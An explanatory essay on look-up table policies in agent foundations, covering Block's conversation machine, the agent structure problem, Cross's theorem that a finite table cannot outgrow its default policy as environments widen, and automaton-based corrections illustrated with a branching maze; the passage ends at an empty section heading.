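# Look-up table policies and how wider classes of environments can rule them out

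## Policies, environments and the look-up table problem

A look-up table policy chooses actions using a finite list that pairs particular situations with particular actions. In every situation missing from the list, it takes the same default action. These policies matter to the study of artificial agents because they can copy any system that does well on a test of limited size. If the list records what the system does in each situation the test can produce, the policy will do as well as the system. So a good result on such a test cannot show, on its own, that a system models its surroundings or plans ahead.

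Philosophers of mind first raised the problem while arguing over whether a machine that converses like a person must be intelligent. It has since been taken up by researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of what an agent is, because they want to infer what goes on inside a system from its performance. They have two main ways to exclude the look-up tables that get in the way of this inference. One is to widen the set of environments in which a policy has to perform until a finite table no longer has enough entries. The other is to limit the length of the program that implements the policy, since a program that contains a long table must itself be long.

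### The policy and its environments

Textbooks on reinforcement learning and parts of control theory usually divide the world into a policy and an environment that exchange signals. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes this exchange as a loop. The environment's state produces an observation. The policy takes in the observation, updates its memory and returns an action. The environment takes in the action, moves to a new state and produces the next observation, and the loop repeats until the run ends. The policy receives only the observation, not the state, so a robot in a maze sees the nearest walls but not the floor plan. The policy also stands outside its environment, so nothing that happens in the maze can damage the robot's memory or rewrite its program. Altair accepts that simplification in order to make any progress.

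The term "policy" covers a thermostat, a chess program, a neural network and a list on a sheet of paper, and it implies nothing about rewards or learning. If a policy is deterministic, its memory depends only on the inputs it has received so far. The policy can then be described without mentioning memory, as a function from a history of observations (and a goal, in settings that supply one) to an action. This function is the policy's behaviour, while the memory and the steps by which the policy updates it are part of its structure.

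An environment class is the set of possible worlds in which one runs and scores a policy. Its members might be different mazes, batches of training data or even laws of physics. Altair calls for a diverse class and uses a maze example to show why. If every environment is a maze without loops, and the score records only whether the policy ever reaches the end, then "stay against the left wall" earns full marks without a model of the maze.

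The score is a single number for the policy's performance across the whole class. Altair's preferred candidate is expected utility, which gives each environment state a value and each environment a probability, then takes the average. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Cross, 2026) uses a simpler score, the sum of the chances of success over every starting state and every goal. A score can also be restated as regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score. Altair does this because a policy can have produced only finitely many sequences of actions by any given moment, so only finitely many scores are possible, and every policy would eventually fail a pass mark that rises without limit. A pass mark stated as a permitted regret avoids this problem because the best policy has zero regret.

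### Behaviour, structure and the agent structure problem

Two programs can sort every list of numbers into the same order but have different structure. One might split the list around a chosen number and sort the pieces, while the other inserts the numbers one at a time into their places. Their behaviour is the same, so a user who cares only about the sorted list can ignore the difference.

The difference between structure and behaviour is harder to ignore when somebody has seen only part of the behaviour. *Behavior versus structure*, a page from the agent foundations group Dovetail, argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general. The second claim is too strong, because a planner with a poor model of a new environment will plan badly in it. Altair claims only that policies with agent structure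 may generalise to more environments than anyone has tried them in, which is enough to make structure worth knowing about.

Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model, a planning process and a representation of values. The world model starts with no information about which world the policy is in and is updated as observations arrive. The planning process generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The representation of values determines which predicted outcome is preferred. Altair reserves the word "agent" for policies built in roughly this way, and calls everything else, or anything still under investigation, a policy.

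The agent structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent structure. On its page *Agent structure problem*, Dovetail finds many precedents outside agent foundations and traces the idea's appearance within the field to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but acknowledged that neither term had a definition. He suggested that the better question might be whether any choice of definitions would make the implication true and useful while keeping its spirit. He mostly thought not, but he expected that trying to find such definitions would teach people what the two terms ought to mean.

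*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) gave a sharper version. It considers a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The desired theorem would show that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching one as, say, the system's size or optimisation power grows. Thomas Kwa, who drafted the statement, offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise theorem and proved it before Wentworth did.

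Kwa's wording lacked the word "robustly", which Wentworth added after a reader pointed out the omission. A discussion under the post shows why the word matters. One commenter proposed a computer that waits a day and then uses a stored exploit to take over machines across the internet, steering distant things without modelling or planning anything. Another replied that this works only until somebody patches the vulnerability, whereas a system with a world model could look for another. A stored response can therefore have large effects but still fail if the world changes after it is stored.

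Wentworth is also strict about what counts as structure. He defines a search process as a component that accepts a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, and that interacts with the rest of the system only through that input and output. It need not enumerate actions and check each one. The world model is also a separable component, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. He does not accept a proof that a system acts *as if* it had these components, so he sets aside the standard coherence theorems, which connect consistent choice with maximising a utility function. Such a proof cannot establish structure, because anything one can prove about a policy's behaviour alone also holds for a table that copies the behaviour.

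Separability is also open to dispute. A commenter on the same post sketched a planner that samples many world models at each step, weights them by how well they fit the data, and adjusts its plan slightly in response to each. In the limit, it should reach the same plan as a system with a separate model and planner, yet its memory holds no single world model. It is hard to judge whether this policy "has a world model", even though it is plainly doing something very like modelling. A look-up table is nothing like this planner, and it makes a convenient test case partly because there is so little about it to dispute.

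Altair restates the problem as a search for a bound. Suppose that every policy has some degree of agent structure, with ideal agents at the top and, perhaps, look-up tables at zero. Altair wants a function that takes a program's length, how long it ran and how well it performed, and returns a minimum degree of agent structure that any such policy must have. A function that always returned zero would be valid but uninformative, so Altair hopes for one that increases as runs lengthen and regret shrinks. In 2024, Altair said this was not yet a conjecture because most of the objects in it lacked definitions. Proofs of more definite statements have appeared since. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that, under stated conditions, a policy with low average regret must have world models and belief-like memory.

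Dovetail considers either answer useful. If the implication mostly holds, the performance figures that developers already collect during training would put a lower bound on how much of an agent a system is. If it fails, systems can do reliably well across many environments without being agents at all, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

### What makes a policy a look-up table

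In Cross's definition, a look-up table policy has a finite set D of inputs and a default action d. Each input is a history together with a goal. For an input in D, the policy returns the action the table lists, and for every other input it returns d. If D is empty, the policy always returns d, and Cross calls it a default policy.

The definition includes a default because a policy must give an action for every input, including those not on the list. A single fixed action is about the simplest default possible. A more elaborate one would introduce the kind of processing that the definition is meant to exclude.

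Programmers often have good reasons to use look-up tables. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a program that needs the product of two whole numbers between 1 and 100. It can multiply them each time, or it can store all 10,000 products in advance and look up the right one, which uses more memory but less computing time. The entries in the table are independent, so if someone changed the entry for 7 × 8 from 56 to 11, every other product would stay correct, whereas an error in the multiplication routine would normally make many products wrong.

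Tables count as degenerate because of this independence between rows. A policy can use what it observes in one situation to help it in another only if something connects the two, and nothing in a table does. Cross compares the inputs to indivisible atoms, because the table lists them one by one and makes no use of a pattern even if every input containing it calls for the same action. The table therefore infers nothing from its observations. It has no model, because it has no component that one could consult about a situation not yet listed, and it does not plan, because any comparison of the outcomes of different actions happened before the run, if at all.

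Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, reports that look-up tables come up regularly in discussions of the agent structure problem as the example of agent-like behaviour without agent-like structure. When a reader asked where tables end and computation begins, Harwood granted that there is a spectrum, since a program might first reduce its input by simple arithmetic and then look up the result. But he held that a table differs in kind from a direct calculation in that it contains the relation between inputs and outputs explicitly, in rows one can point to.

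Cross's definition avoids the spectrum because it depends only on a policy's outputs. A policy is a look-up table policy if all but finitely many inputs lead to the same action. This makes proofs possible, but some of the resulting classifications are odd. A sophisticated planner that does the same thing in all but a million situations counts as a table. A mixed program that looks things up after a little arithmetic usually does not, since it can give varied answers on infinitely many inputs. A proof that a policy is "not a look-up table" in this sense is therefore a result about the spread of its outputs, and conclusions about how the policy works require a further argument.

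### Block's conversation machine

The best-known look-up table in philosophy comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). The paper argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone might say in conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. If that view of intelligence is correct, the test measures the right thing.

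Block considers a test that lasts an hour. A typist can type only so much in that time, so the set of all possible exchanges is finite, though enormous. In some of these exchanges, everything the second party types makes sense. He imagines a large, clever and well-funded team that writes out all the sensible exchanges, perhaps by asking at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them on tape. A very simple machine then uses the tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up.

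In a tidier variant, the team stores a branching tree with one reply for each remark the judge could make at each point. This is almost exactly a look-up table policy as defined above, with the conversation so far as the input and the reply as the action. It never needs its default, because the tree covers every conversation that can occur within the hour.

The machine is built to respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He also extends the argument beyond conversation. If a being's senses register only finitely many distinct patterns in a given time, a team could in principle catalogue its entire stream of experience for that time, and a robot with the catalogue could act in every situation as a person would.

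The machine is of course impossible to build. Block's own rough figure, from 100 sentences and 10^15 meaningful candidates for each, is 10^1500 strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a more careful estimate for the tree. Even if the rules confine the judge to short messages made up mostly of common words, there are some 3.3 × 10^367 things to say at a single turn, whereas the observable universe contains about 2 × 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists normally speak of. Over roughly 50 exchanges he arrives at about 10^17,500 nodes. (Straight multiplication gives an exponent nearer 18,350, which helps nobody.)

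Block replies that he needs only the logical possibility of the machine, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. The same reply works for the agent structure problem as long as the problem is purely mathematical, because a theorem about all policies has to hold even for those too big to fit in the universe. It works less well against someone drawing conclusions about actual systems, who can fairly object that no actual system is a table of that size. But many real tests are much smaller than an hour of free conversation, and a table for a small enough test is feasible.

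Not everyone accepts Block's reasoning about the machine. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the nature of its linguistic behaviour, rather than of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott, who credits John McCarthy with a passing mention of the idea in 1956, thinks people are wrong to focus on the trivial look-up step and ignore the table. If cognitive science one day produced a working computational model of a mind, an automatic procedure could rewrite that program as one gigantic table, by steps that preserve its output. McDermott sees no good reason to deny mental states to the rewritten program if one was willing to attribute them to the original. In a footnote, Block had considered something close to the opposite case, a machine of the same design that came about through a cosmic accident, without clever designers. He held that it would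 be just as unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary.

Garrabrant also considers where a look-up table comes from. He says a giant table is not directly a counterexample to the idea that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, because the only way to find a table that behaves like an agent may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. A short program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to pick out the good table, and that may take an agent. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to one's attention.

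This reply is partly right. A table that does well on a hard test contains a great deal of information about the test, and such information does not arise by luck. Evolution would also count as a source, and Garrabrant is inclined to define architecture broadly enough to include it. He discusses the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine in response to a fixed stimulus; any search took place in the selection of its ancestors. But the reply saves the implication by applying it to the table's origin instead of the table itself. Knowing that a capable process produced the table doesn't help anyone predict what it will do in a situation it does not list, where it will take its default action. Wentworth and Altair both ask about the structure of the system itself, and for that question the table remains a counterexample until some condition rules it out.

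### For every test a table, for every table a test

Block remarks that there is nothing special about the hour. For a test of any given length, the team could prepare a tape of that length. McDermott stresses the other side of the same fact: the argument needs a time limit that everybody knows in advance, since otherwise a simple table would not be adequate. (It also needs judges who cannot compare notes, or they would notice that their respondents were all reading from the same table.)

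These remarks are consistent because they differ in whether the test or the table is chosen first. If the test comes first, then for every bounded test there is a table that passes it. Cross states the general result that, for any finite environment, a finite table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance by listing the best action for more and more inputs. If the table comes first, the tester has the advantage, because they can look for a situation that the table does not list. The two results are compatible in the same way that every whole number has a larger one, though no whole number is larger than all the others.

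The first ordering explains why raising the required score does not help. If the environment class is finite and known beforehand, then for any required score, some table achieves it or comes arbitrarily close. The second ordering explains why widening the environment class might work. Altair suggests this remedy in a few lines, as a requirement that policies be robust, and Cross has since turned it into a theorem about tables in a growing environment. Unlike a limit on program length, the remedy requires only more behaviour from a policy and places no conditions on its internals.

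Block anticipated the objection that his test has a fixed length, whereas a proper test would last for a time that nobody knew beforehand. He answers that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation test for ninety years and none could for five hundred. The objector can reply that human limits come from boredom, forgetting and death, and that the underlying ability has no such bound. Block readily accepts this, but he thinks it undermines the behaviourist's position, because deciding which limits to disregard requires a theory of the internal mechanisms, and a behaviourist may not appeal to one.

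He also describes a machine whose programmers keep adding to the tape during the conversation without hearing the questions. That machine could last indefinitely, but it is not a finite table, and it is not a look-up table policy under the definition used here.

The second ordering should be stated as a possibility: for every finite table, there may be a test that it fails. Harwood gives the basic argument in the discussion of his post. Suppose a program computes a function correctly on every possible input. A finite table has entries for only finitely many inputs. If there are more possible inputs than entries, some input has no entry, and Harwood says the table will not return the right value for it. So a structural difference between a table and a calculation must produce a difference in behaviour on some input, even if the two agree over a very large domain.

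The argument as stated has a gap, because the table returns a default action for inputs outside its rows, and that action may be correct. If the correct action is "left" on all but a thousand inputs, then a table with a thousand rows and the default "left" is right everywhere, and no test will distinguish it from the program. To guarantee a difference, f must take at least two values infinitely often. Harwood notes the other exception, which arises when the number of possible inputs is finite and the table covers them all. The table then agrees with the program on every input, and he accepts that not much of a distinction remains. He thinks such cases are rare among interesting systems. People do not store an entry for every possible sensory input, and a language model could not store a separate entry for every sentence that someone could type into it.

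Both exceptions concern the environment class rather than the table. Whether widening the class can rule out a given table depends on which situations it adds and whether one fixed action is good enough in them.

### The branching maze

In a small example, there is one maze for each depth k. Every route through it passes k junctions, with a left and a right turn at each, so the maze has 2^k exits. Any exit may be the goal. The policy receives the goal's address, such as left-right-left, and at each junction it observes the turns it has taken so far. It cannot go back, and it succeeds if it leaves by the goal exit. Under these rules, Altair's wall-following rule becomes "always turn left", which finds only one exit at each depth.

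A look-up table policy needs three rows to reach the exit left-right-left, one for each junction on the way. For this goal, the first row lists "left" when no turns have been taken, the second lists "right" after a left turn, and the third lists "left" after a left turn and then a right turn. There are 2^k goals at depth k, and each needs k rows, for a total of k·2^k. A table that covers every goal at every depth up to n therefore has (n − 1)·2^(n+1) + 2 rows.

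| Depth | Exits at this depth | Rows for this depth | Rows for all depths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 34 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 18,434 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 39,845,890 |

These counts assume that the table lists every turn. If "left" were the default, the table could omit every "left" row, exactly half of the total, and would need only 9,217 rows for depth 10. The number of rows would still grow at the same rate with depth.

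Whether the table passes depends on whether the test's limit or the table is announced first. If the tester announces that the test will stop at depth 10, the table with 18,434 rows passes without a mistake. But if the table is announced first, the tester can move on to depth 11, which has 2,048 exits, and none of the goals there appears in any row. The table then uses its default at every junction and reaches only one exit. Covering depth 11 would take 22,528 new rows, more than the original table had, and the larger table would still fail at depth 12.

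A policy can succeed at every depth by taking the turn at the j-th junction that the j-th letter of the address gives, and it takes only a line or two to write. This policy is not much of an agent, because it follows directions without predicting anything or weighing alternatives. Filling in the table doesn't require an agent either, since a loop that copies out the letters of each address will produce all 18,434 rows.

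## Proof that a finite table falls behind as the environment grows

In 2024, Altair suggested that for any finite table there might be a larger environment class in which the table no longer performs well, because it has no rows for the situations the larger class adds. Policies with agent structure would not necessarily fail this way. Altair proved neither claim. Altair also considered letting the size of the environment class go to infinity, which might rule out tables even with no limit on program length.

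Winter Cross, a mathematician who does agent foundations research with Dovetail, proved a version of the first claim during a fellowship there. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists Cross's presentation of the result for 7 February 2026. The proof shows that a table's score can never exceed its default action's score by more than a fixed amount, however large the environment becomes. Cross then argues that if a finite automaton implements a policy whose lead over the default action keeps growing, the policy must have a certain kind of internal structure.

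### Growing environments and growing scores

Cross starts with an infinite sequence of finite environments, E₁, E₂, E₃, .... Each is a controlled Markov process, with a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. It has no built-in reward. Each environment contains all the states and transitions of the one before it, and the new states form a layer around the old ones. The probabilities of moving from an old state to old states already add up to one, so a run that starts in an old state never reaches the new layer. The larger environment is a harder test only because runs can start in new states and have new goals.

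Most of this framework comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). However, that paper assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is impossible here once there is a second layer.

Each environment Eₙ also has a finite set of goals, which includes all the goals of the smaller environments. A goal can be anything at all, as long as a policy and a starting state determine the probability of achieving it. A starting state and a goal together make a starting condition. If Cₙ is the set of all starting conditions in Eₙ, the performance of a policy π is

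Perfₙ(π) = the sum, over every c in Cₙ, of P(π succeeds from c).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and the number of starting conditions. The score cannot fall as n increases, because runs from the old starting conditions are unchanged and the new starting conditions add only nonnegative terms.

Robustness is the rate at which this total grows with n, ignoring constant factors. A policy that scores n² is more robust than one that scores 1,000n, even though it scores lower until n reaches 1,000. The least robust policies have scores that stop growing. The score of a policy that always succeeds grows as fast as the number of starting conditions. That rate may be unachievable, because a goal in the outer layer can be impossible to reach from a starting state further in.

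### Why a table stays close to its default

Let T be a table with default action d, and let d also stand for the default policy that always takes that action. Each of T's finitely many rows lists a goal and a history that begins with the starting state, so each row contains exactly one starting condition. Let K be the number of different starting conditions in the rows. K is at most the number of rows, so it is finite.

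Suppose a run begins from a starting condition that appears in none of the rows. The starting state and the goal stay the same for the whole run, so every input to T contains that starting condition. No row ever matches, so T takes its default action at every step and has the same chance of success as the default policy.

If the starting condition does appear in a row, T may do better than the default policy. It may also run out of rows partway through, because chance events and repeated visits to a state can produce more histories than the table lists. For the bound, it is enough that the chance of success is never more than 1. There are at most K such terms, and the rest of the sum is no larger than the default policy's total score, so

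Perfₙ(T) ≤ K + Perfₙ(d).

By the same argument, T can lose at most K successes that the default policy would have had, so the two scores never differ by more than K. Since K depends on the table and not on n, if the default policy's score grows without bound, the table's score grows at the same rate.

The proof requires the history to show the exact starting state, which it does because Richens and colleagues assume that the policy observes the environment fully. If a robot saw only the nearest walls, a single row could apply to infinitely many starting states, and K might not be finite.

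Cross states the bound in terms of growth rates, as the claim that a table is no more robust than its default policy. To derive this, Cross absorbs the constant K into a multiple of the default policy's score. This works if the default policy ever succeeds, because from then on its score is at least some positive number, and K is at most some multiple of that number. The step fails if the default policy never succeeds, because its score is then always zero, and no multiple of zero is as large as K.

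This matters if, in the branching maze, the exits that a policy reaches by always turning left or always turning right are never goals. Both default policies then score zero at every depth, while a table that covers the remaining goals down to depth 10 scores 2,026 at that depth and every greater one. Strictly speaking, this table is more robust than both default policies. Comparing scores with the sum K + Perfₙ(d) avoids the problem, because the table's score never exceeds that sum. A policy then counts as outgrowing a default only if its lead over that default increases without limit, which is impossible for a table with that default.

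The theorem compares a table only with its own default policy. Cross acknowledges that this default could be very robust in some environments, and the bound would then rule out very little. However, Cross expects more complex policies to do better in structured and complex environments.

### The scores in the branching maze

The branching maze doesn't fit into Cross's nested sequence, because a new junction behind an old exit would give that exit a transition it did not have before. However, Cross says in a footnote that the result also holds for a single environment to which one keeps adding goals and, with a slightly altered proof, for a sequence of separate environments. Cross does not spell out the change to the proof, but it is short. The starting conditions in a table's rows come from only finitely many environments, so in every environment after the last of these, the table acts exactly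 like its default policy.

Let the score at n be the total over the mazes of depth 1 to n, with every run starting at the entrance. The rule that follows the goal's address reaches every exit, so it scores 2 + 4 + … + 2^n, or 2^(n+1) − 2. The policy that always turns left reaches one exit in each maze, so it scores n. A table that is complete to depth 10 and defaults to "left" reaches all 2,046 exits of the first ten mazes and one exit in each deeper maze.

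| Greatest depth | Rule that follows the goal | Table complete to depth 10 | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 2,046 | 10 |
| 11 | 4,094 | 2,047 | 11 |
| 15 | 65,534 | 2,051 | 15 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 2,056 | 20 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 2,066 | 30 |

Beyond depth 10, the table gains one point per maze, the same as its default policy. Its score is about a thousandth of that of the rule that follows the goal at depth 20, and about a millionth at depth 30. At depth 20, the bound is 2,046 + 20 = 2,066 points, which is ten more than the table scores because the bound counts the leftmost exit of each of the first ten mazes twice.

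A larger table only postpones the problem. A table complete to depth 19 has 18,874,370 rows and scores 1,048,575 at depth 20, exactly half of the maximum. At depth 30, it scores only about 1/2,000 of the maximum.

Scores at finitely many depths cannot establish a rate of growth, however, since a table with 39,845,890 rows matches the rule at every depth up to 20. They do set a minimum table size. A table with R rows contains at most R starting conditions, so it can beat its default policy by at most R points. In the maze, a score of 2,097,150 at depth 20 therefore rules out every table with fewer than 2,097,130 rows. A perfect table with "left" as its default would need far more, 19,922,945 rows, because the bound assumes that one row is enough to secure a goal.

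Stating the bound as a difference also excludes some policies that comparing growth rates does not. Suppose a policy reads only the first letter of the goal's address and turns that way at every junction. It reaches the goal only when the goal is the leftmost or rightmost exit, so it scores 2n. Cross's ordering ignores constant factors, so it ranks this policy equal to the two default policies, which score n each. But the policy outscores each of them by n, which grows without limit, so it cannot be a finite table. It is still a very poor policy, scoring 40 points out of more than two million at depth 20.

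### Policies as finite automata

All of this concerns only behaviour. Any conclusion about structure requires an assumption about what goes on inside a policy, and Cross assumes that a deterministic finite automaton implements it.

Such an automaton has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. In the standard version, the automaton accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Cross instead attaches an action to each state, has the automaton output the action for the state it ends in, and calls the result a deterministic finite classifier. An encoding turns each input to the policy, which consists of a history and a goal, into a string for the automaton to read. Cross requires only that different inputs get different strings.

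A default policy needs one state, and every symbol leads back to it. A table needs a branching tree with a separate end point for each string it lists, followed by one more state that gives the default action. Once the automaton enters this last state, it never leaves, whatever it reads. Cross uses the term "atomic classifier" for any automaton that behaves like a look-up table in this way, even if some of its branches have been merged to save states.

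Other researchers use finite automata as models of policies. Tappler, Kurečka and colleagues train a recurrent neural network to act with incomplete information, then construct a finite-state controller that imitates it. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (2025) classifies AI agents by the memory their software framework allows, and treats those with a fixed, finite memory as finite-state machines. Modelling a policy as a finite automaton puts a fixed limit on its memory. Vardhan, another Dovetail fellow, contrasts finite-state agents with a Turing machine, which can use an unlimited tape even while it interacts with an environment.

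Whether this limit matters in the maze depends on the encoding. Suppose that each string gives the goal's address first and then the turns taken so far. The automaton has to store the address while it reads the turns, but it has only a fixed number of states, q. If two addresses of the same length leave it in the same state, it takes the same turns and reaches the same exit for both, so it can succeed on at most one of them. The automaton therefore reaches at most q exits in each maze and scores at most q·n. With this encoding, no finite automaton's score outgrows those of the default policies by more than a constant factor, and none meets Cross's condition for a robust policy.

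A different encoding, which pairs each turn already taken with the corresponding letter of the address, removes the difficulty. The automaton then only has to skip the pairs and output the first unpaired letter. It can do this with three states, staying in the first while it reads pairs and then moving permanently to a "left" or "right" state.

The encoding can even do all of the policy's computation. For any policy, each string can begin with a symbol for the action the policy would take, followed by symbols that identify the input. An automaton can then implement the policy by reading the first symbol and ignoring the rest. Cross's condition allows this encoding because different inputs still get different strings. So a result about the automaton is informative about the policy only if the encoding is fixed in advance and is itself simple.

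### One loop or two

Suppose a policy outgrows every default policy and so cannot be a table. There are finitely many actions and infinitely many inputs, so the policy must assign at least one action to infinitely many inputs. If there were only one such action, all but finitely many inputs would lead to it, and the policy would be a table. The policy must therefore assign at least two actions to infinitely many inputs each.

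Suppose that a finite automaton with q states implements the policy and gives the action "left" for infinitely many strings. Only finitely many strings have fewer than q symbols, so at least one string that leads to "left" has q or more. While reading that string, the automaton goes through a sequence of at least q + 1 states, counting the first, so it must visit some state twice. The part of the string between the two visits takes the automaton round a loop, and repeating that part any number of times still leads to "left". The same argument applies to "right".

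Cross concludes that the automaton must contain at least two distinct loops, because the two actions belong to different states. This last step is mistaken. A counterexample is a two-state automaton in which every symbol switches the state. If it starts in the state for "left", it gives "left" after an even number of symbols and "right" after an odd number. Infinitely many strings lead to each action, yet the only loop passes through both states.

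A robust policy can have this automaton. Suppose the only goal in each maze is the exit at the end of the path left, right, left, right and so on. A policy that alternates its turns reaches the goal at every depth and scores n. "Always left" succeeds only at depth 1 and "always right" never succeeds, so the alternating policy's score outgrows both of theirs. If we number the possible inputs, using even numbers for those that call for "left" and odd numbers for those that call for "right", and encode each input as that many identical strokes, the two-state automaton implements the policy with its single loop.

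The result needs a different statement, and Badr and Shipman (2018), in *The DFAs of Finitely Different Languages*, supply the right concept. They divide the states of an automaton into a finite part and an infinite part. The infinite part consists of every state that lies on a loop or can be reached from one, and these are exactly the states at which infinitely many strings end. With this division, Cross's conclusion becomes:

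If a finite automaton implements a policy that outgrows every default policy, then the infinite part of the automaton contains at least two states with different actions.

Infinitely many strings lead to "left", but only finitely many states give "left", so infinitely many of these strings must end at the same state. That state belongs to the infinite part. The same reasoning shows that the infinite part also contains a state that gives "right". The two states are different because they give different actions.

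The alternating automaton satisfies this statement because both of its states lie on the loop. An atomic classifier does not, because every state in its infinite part gives the default action. Once the automaton reaches that part, no further symbol can change its output, so these states are equivalent and one can merge them into a single state. A loop alone therefore doesn't show that an automaton satisfies the statement. Even a default policy has a loop, since an automaton with finitely many states must return to some state if it reads for long enough.

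Cross's pictures show three forms of the extra structure: two states that the automaton never leaves, a loop through more than one state, or a state that can lead back to itself but also has a way out. With the corrected statement, this list is complete. Suppose that no loop passes through more than one state and that the automaton never leaves only one state. The infinite part contains at least one other state. Either that state can lead back to itself and also has a way out, or it can be reached from another state with both properties.

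Adding rows to a policy cannot remove this structure. Badr and Shipman prove that if two automata disagree on only finitely many strings, and each has as few states as its behaviour allows, then their infinite parts match state for state. (Their automata accept or reject, which is enough for a maze with two actions.) So if we add a million exceptions to the alternating policy, the smallest automaton for the new policy still contains the same two-state loop, with a large tree in front of it.

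Hyper-minimisation, by contrast, reduces a table to its default policy. *Hyper-Minimization for Deterministic Register Automata* (2026) describes the basic version. The procedure reduces an automaton to the fewest states that preserve its behaviour, then looks for states that come before every loop. It merges each of these into another state whenever the two give different results for only finitely many continuations. In a table's automaton, every state in the tree can be merged with the default state, which leaves only the one-state automaton of the default policy. By this measure, even a table with a billion rows has no more lasting structure than a policy that always takes the same action.

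### The distance from loops to agent structure

Cross interprets the loops as a sign that the policy exploits a nontrivial pattern in how its actions relate to the goals. In Cross's view, this "points vaguely in the direction of agent structure" but is far from enough to call a policy an agent. Cross hopes more modestly that recognising patterns between inputs may be one part of a natural definition of agent structure.

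The maze policies suggest that even this is an overstatement. The alternating policy has the required structure, though it only tracks whether the next turn should be left or right. The three-state automaton scores perfectly at every depth but still only follows directions. A planner with limited memory would also have loops of this kind if it outgrew every default policy. The theorem distinguishes all three from the tables but not from one another.

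The encoding weakens the interpretation further. If the first symbol of each string already gives the right action, the automaton's infinite part consists of one state for each action that the policy uses infinitely often, plus perhaps a few others, and the automaton never leaves any of these states. It satisfies the theorem without recognising any pattern, because the designer of the encoding has already matched each input to its action. Only the claim about behaviour, that at least two actions are each used for infinitely many inputs, holds under every encoding.

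Cross reports in another footnote that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack, an unlimited memory in which only the top item can be read or removed. The bound on a table's score stays the same because its proof doesn't depend on how a policy is implemented. Cross does not give the structural half of the argument, but pushdown automata have a standard property that corresponds to the loops. If a pushdown automaton gives the same action for infinitely many strings, some long string among them contains one or two parts that can be repeated without changing the action, provided that two parts are repeated the same number of times.

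With a stack, the automaton can find the next direction in a maze of any depth if the string gives the goal's address backwards and then the turns taken. It puts the address on the stack as it reads, leaving the first letter on top. It then removes one letter for each turn, and the letter left on top is the next direction. A finite automaton reading the same strings has only a fixed number of states in which to store the whole address. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* similarly models AI agents with stack-like memory as pushdown or recursive machines.

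Cross proposes extending the result to deterministic Turing machines, or making stronger assumptions about the environment. Cross thinks well-chosen assumptions might force a robust policy to contain parts that act like a world model, a search process or a representation of values. The present theorem cannot show that a policy needs any of these parts, because it assumes so little about the environments and goals that it also covers mazes in which a policy only has to alternate its turns.

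## Ways of widening the environment class that do not exclude tables

Cross's bound holds only if every enlargement of the environment class adds starting conditions that the table does not list, and the score counts late additions as fully as early ones. A class can grow without limit and still not meet one of these requirements, in which case a finite table may do as well as any agent.

### Tables that list every possible history

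Suppose a policy can receive m different observations, with m at least 2, and every run stops after T steps. The policy can encounter m histories of one observation, m² histories of two observations, and so on. The total number of histories is

m + m² + … + m^T = (m^(T+1) − m)/(m − 1).

A table with one row for each of these histories can copy any deterministic policy in every environment that has the same observations and time limit. When the policy and the table run in the same environment, they take the same action as long as they have received the same history, so the environment gives both the same next observation, or the same chance of each possible one. The two runs therefore match until the time limit. This holds in every such environment, so the class can grow to include infinitely many of them without the table needing another row. If each run also has a goal from a finite list,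 the table needs one row for each combination of history and goal, which is still a finite number.

With two observations and 20 steps, the table has 2,097,150 rows. If there are also two actions, the action column takes up about 256 kilobytes. With 300 steps, the table has about 4 × 10^90 rows, so nobody could build it. According to Alex's Notes, a website with study notes on artificial intelligence, the known universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms, and a table for chess would have 10^150 entries.

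*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, explains that one could in principle fill in such a table by trying every sequence of observations on the agent and recording its responses. It adds that for most agents the table would be infinite without a limit on the length of the sequences. Its running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world with two squares, each clean or dirty. The machine observes which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible observations. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the complete table has about 1.5 × 10^602 rows.

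This is a problem for Altair's suggestion that a larger environment class might rule out any given table. In Altair's formalism, all environments share one alphabet of observations, and the score measures performance up to a given time. If that time stays fixed, adding environments cannot rule out the complete table. The runs must also get longer, or the number of distinguishable observations or goals must grow. Cross's environments meet this condition because each new layer contains new states, which the policy can observe. In the branching maze, both the runs and the list of goals get longer with depth.

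### Averages that give late environments little weight

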